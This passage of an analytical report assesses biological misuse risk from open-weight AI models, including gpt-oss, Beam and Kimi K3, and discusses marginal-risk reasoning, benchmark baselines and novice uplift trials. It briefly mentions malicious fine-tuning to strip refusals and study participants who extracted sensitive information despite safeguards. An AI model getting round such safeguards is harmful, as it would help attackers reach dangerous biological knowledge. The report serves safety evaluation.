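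METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage from its discussion of these criteria at OpenAI's request. The passage described how the published study differed from the earlier draft.

Whether the models outperform experts on the Tacit Knowledge test depends on which baseline OpenAI uses. Every model in the model card beat 63 per cent, the 80th percentile of individual experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent, which counts their most common answer as their joint answer. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI calls the 54 per cent baseline an 80th percentile in the study but a consensus score in the model card.

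ProtocolQA mattered because, by METR's count, it was the only one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. o3 later fell short on TroubleshootingBench as well. One outside reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI refused, saying this would leave a major gap.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that specialists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own fields in SecureBio's full virology test. o3 scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the specialists in direct comparisons. A score close to o3's is therefore not a sign of weak biological knowledge. OpenAI's case that gpt-oss was below High depends heavily on whether it judged o3 correctly.

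Greenblatt wasn't convinced that the tests ruled out a High rating for gpt-oss or a substantial number of deaths from models at this level. He guessed that there was perhaps a 25 per cent chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High, and a 35 per cent chance that o3 would. He accepted that the tests gave fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models. He tentatively supported the release, mainly because he expected open models to help safety research.

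## Whether open-weight releases have added to the risk

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because other developers had already published models nearly as good at biology. This is a reasonable consideration, since withholding a model does little if an attacker can download an equivalent. But the comparison covers only one release at a time, and developers have published many more open models since.

### The case for judging by marginal risk

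The argument predates R1. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add relative to a baseline such as existing technologies or closed models. Most of the paper's 25 authors were academics or worked for non-profits, but some worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

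One of their examples was biology. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but people can also find it on the internet. They cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. They also doubted that a lack of information was the main thing stopping attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing a risk: naming the threat and the likely attackers, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, showing what open models add, considering how easily defences could adapt, and stating the uncertainties. Six of the seven misuse studies they checked were incomplete by this standard. In their view, none of the six could therefore show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong. Using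 the same method, they did find that open image models had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their method for estimating the risk added by gpt-oss could not settle whether to release a model, because it gives no way to weigh that risk against the benefits. The estimated risk also depends on what the model is compared with. gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of the open models available in August 2025. But by publishing the weights instead of offering the model only through its servers, OpenAI gave up the ability to monitor its use and withdraw it.

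### From R1 to gpt-oss

OpenAI emphasized marginal risk more for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases. Wallace and colleagues explained that this was because a developer can do little about misuse once the weights are public. The same fact could equally justify more attention to absolute risk.

R1-0528 was one of the three open models in OpenAI's baseline. It was a fair comparison for gpt-oss because it refused so few requests that almost anyone could already get any information it could provide. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with a model that had been criticised for its weak safeguards.

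OpenAI could probably have made the same case without R1, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking did about as well on several of the tests. But the practice of comparing new models with earlier open ones has continued. When Reflection assessed Beam in November 2026, its baseline of 12 open models included gpt-oss-120b.

### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues raised the main objection to this reasoning themselves. They warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or even Critical capability without any single release being a clear leap, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

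Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a biology test, each new release adds 3 points, and developers count a rise of 5 points as material.

| Release | Score | Rise over previous best | Rise over original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 55 | 3 | 15 |

If developers compare each model with the previous best, every release passes, even though the score rises by 15 points in total, three times the amount they consider material. If they compare each model with the original score of 40 instead, the second release fails.

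A fixed baseline shows the trend, but it doesn't solve the developer's dilemma. If the fifth developer holds its model back, attackers can still use the fourth developer's model, which scores 52. Each developer can be right that its own decision matters little, even though the releases together matter a good deal. Stopping the rise would take an agreement among developers or a rule that binds them all.

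The example also simplifies the problem. Biology tests with about 100 questions can't reliably detect a 3-point rise, so a developer might not notice a single step. The risk doesn't grow with the number of models either, because an attacker gains little from having five equally good ones. A 15-point rise in a test score could mean a large change in what attackers can do, or almost none.

OpenAI's High threshold offers some protection against this kind of drift because its baseline is fixed at 2021. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which a release is acceptable. But they also suggest lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. Because that frontier keeps advancing, a model could qualify for lighter checks with abilities that would have worried people a year or two earlier.

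Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a more gradual approach. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave Z.ai time to find problems while it could still withhold the weights, but as with any other open release, it could not recall them once they were published.

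### How far the baseline has moved

Open models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026 and performed similarly to GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the gap looked more like two months. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

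CAISI calculates these lags by using results from many benchmarks to estimate both how hard each question is and how capable each model is. This lets it compare models tested on different questions. For V4 Pro, it gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

OpenAI had treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology and considered extra biological safeguards necessary for it. By April 2026, anyone could download V4 Pro, which was about as capable overall. This doesn't show that V4 Pro would also count as High, because OpenAI had rated its models High as a precaution and none of CAISI's five areas was biological risk.

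The overall lag could also overstate how far behind open models are in biology. V4 Pro scored 32 per cent on CAISI's main cybersecurity test, against 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was much smaller on FrontierScience, which mixes physics, chemistry and biology, where V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent. If biology is more like the rest of science than like cybersecurity, open models may be less than eight months behind in it.

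### Reflection's tests of Beam

Reflection provides more direct evidence on biology from running Beam and the 12 other open models on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. All 13 models, including gpt-oss-120b, scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent, above the 31 per cent that is enough to beat the median specialist answering questions in their own field.

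Open models also did well in virology. On the text-only questions in SecureBio's updated virology test, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 per cent and Beam 52 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for experts. o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, had scored 43.8 per cent on the full original test. The questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the best open models have probably overtaken o3 on this kind of question.

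Beam had the highest score on the pathogen test, yet Reflection rated its biological risk as "Limited". Reflection defines this as not materially shifting the balance between attack and defence, or materially expanding the threat, compared with similar open models. Four other models scored within about a point of Beam, so its lead added almost nothing. Beam also came only eleventh on each of two longer design tasks that models carried out with software tools. Reflection's conclusion about marginal risk is therefore reasonable, but the rating is little evidence of how dangerous the whole group has become.

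Reflection does not mention malicious fine-tuning in its account of the biology tests. Beam declined 4.9 per cent of the questions on one test, so at least some of its refusal behaviour was still active. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was more demanding because it included malicious fine-tuning.

### A trial without a control group

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a stronger open model from Moonshot. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a known pandemic virus, using only their assigned model for help. An expert scored the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory.

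The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this, because every participant had a model. Participants using Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points, but without a comparison group that had only a search engine, it's impossible to tell how much of that score, if any, was uplift.

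The 17 scores of zero do allow a weaker conclusion. Nobody can score below zero, so the models can't have raised those people's scores. The score of 56 is harder to explain. With a control group, Reflection could have begun to find out whether anyone ever gets such a result without a model. One success among ten people is also compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent.

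Beam's users may have been held back in the trial because Beam refuses far more biological requests than Kimi K3 does. An attacker could retrain Beam to stop refusing, so the trial does not show that Beam is less capable of helping an attacker than Kimi K3.

### Trials that compare novices with and without models

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone, as a control group, or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants spent up to eight weeks on five safe tasks that resembled stages of producing a virus. The companies' safety filters were off, and nobody used an open-weight model.

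Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though chance could explain this difference. They also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

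In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, and they estimated afterwards that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result is good evidence against a very large effect but can't rule out a moderate one.

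Novices gained much more on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The study had 57 participants, and the models available included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Since the two trials used several of the same models, the difference between their results probably has more to do with the tasks than the models. Much of what helps a person answer a question about laboratory work doesn't seem to help them do it.

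Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 per cent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' point that closed models are not automatically a safe alternative to open ones.

Neither trial isolates the effect of an open-weight model. But if the eight-month lag roughly holds for biology, open models had matched the models used in the laboratory trial by about spring 2026. The trial would then be a rough guide to how much those open models could help a novice. It would be a weaker guide to the effect of newer models, such as Kimi K3, released in July, or to the effect on people with more training.

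Even a reliable measure of uplift would not directly measure the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future version of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Fivefold uplift is well above the range that Hong and colleagues considered plausible for mid-2025 models.

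### Where the two sides disagree

Amodei and Clark expect the danger to grow as models become more capable. Models' knowledge has changed in the direction they expected. The laboratory evidence is much weaker and doesn't show that models had reached the point that worried Amodei.

OpenAI in 2025 and Reflection in 2026 argued that their own releases added little to the risk. Reflection also pointed to barriers outside the model, which probably include what its novice trial did not cover, such as hands-on skill, materials, equipment and whether a plan would work in practice. Even if these arguments are right, the overall risk could still be rising. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. They called for ways to stop people retraining models for harm, and for more investment in protecting society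 against biological threats.

The main disagreement is about how much the barriers outside the model still protect people. Those who think these barriers remain strong can cite the low completion rates in the laboratory trial, while others think they are weakening and can point out that the trial used models from 2025 and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Existing tests can't settle the question because they measure the knowledge of current open models much better than their effect on people doing laboratory work.

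### Reasoning or general progress

It is also unclear how much of the models' improvement in biology comes from reasoning. Newer models differ from older ones in size, training data and tool use as well as in how long they reason. None of the biology studies discussed so far separates the effects of these differences.

OpenAI's results for gpt-oss weakly suggest that reasoning helps more with diagnosis than with recall. Kimi K2, in the version available at the time, answered without a long chain of thought. It did as well as the retrained gpt-oss on the Tacit Knowledge test but significantly worse on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues similarly suggested that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning. But Kimi K2 and gpt-oss differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what caused the gap.

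A cleaner comparison would use the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, which gpt-oss allows. But Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss only at its highest setting, and Reflection ran every model at the highest effort available.
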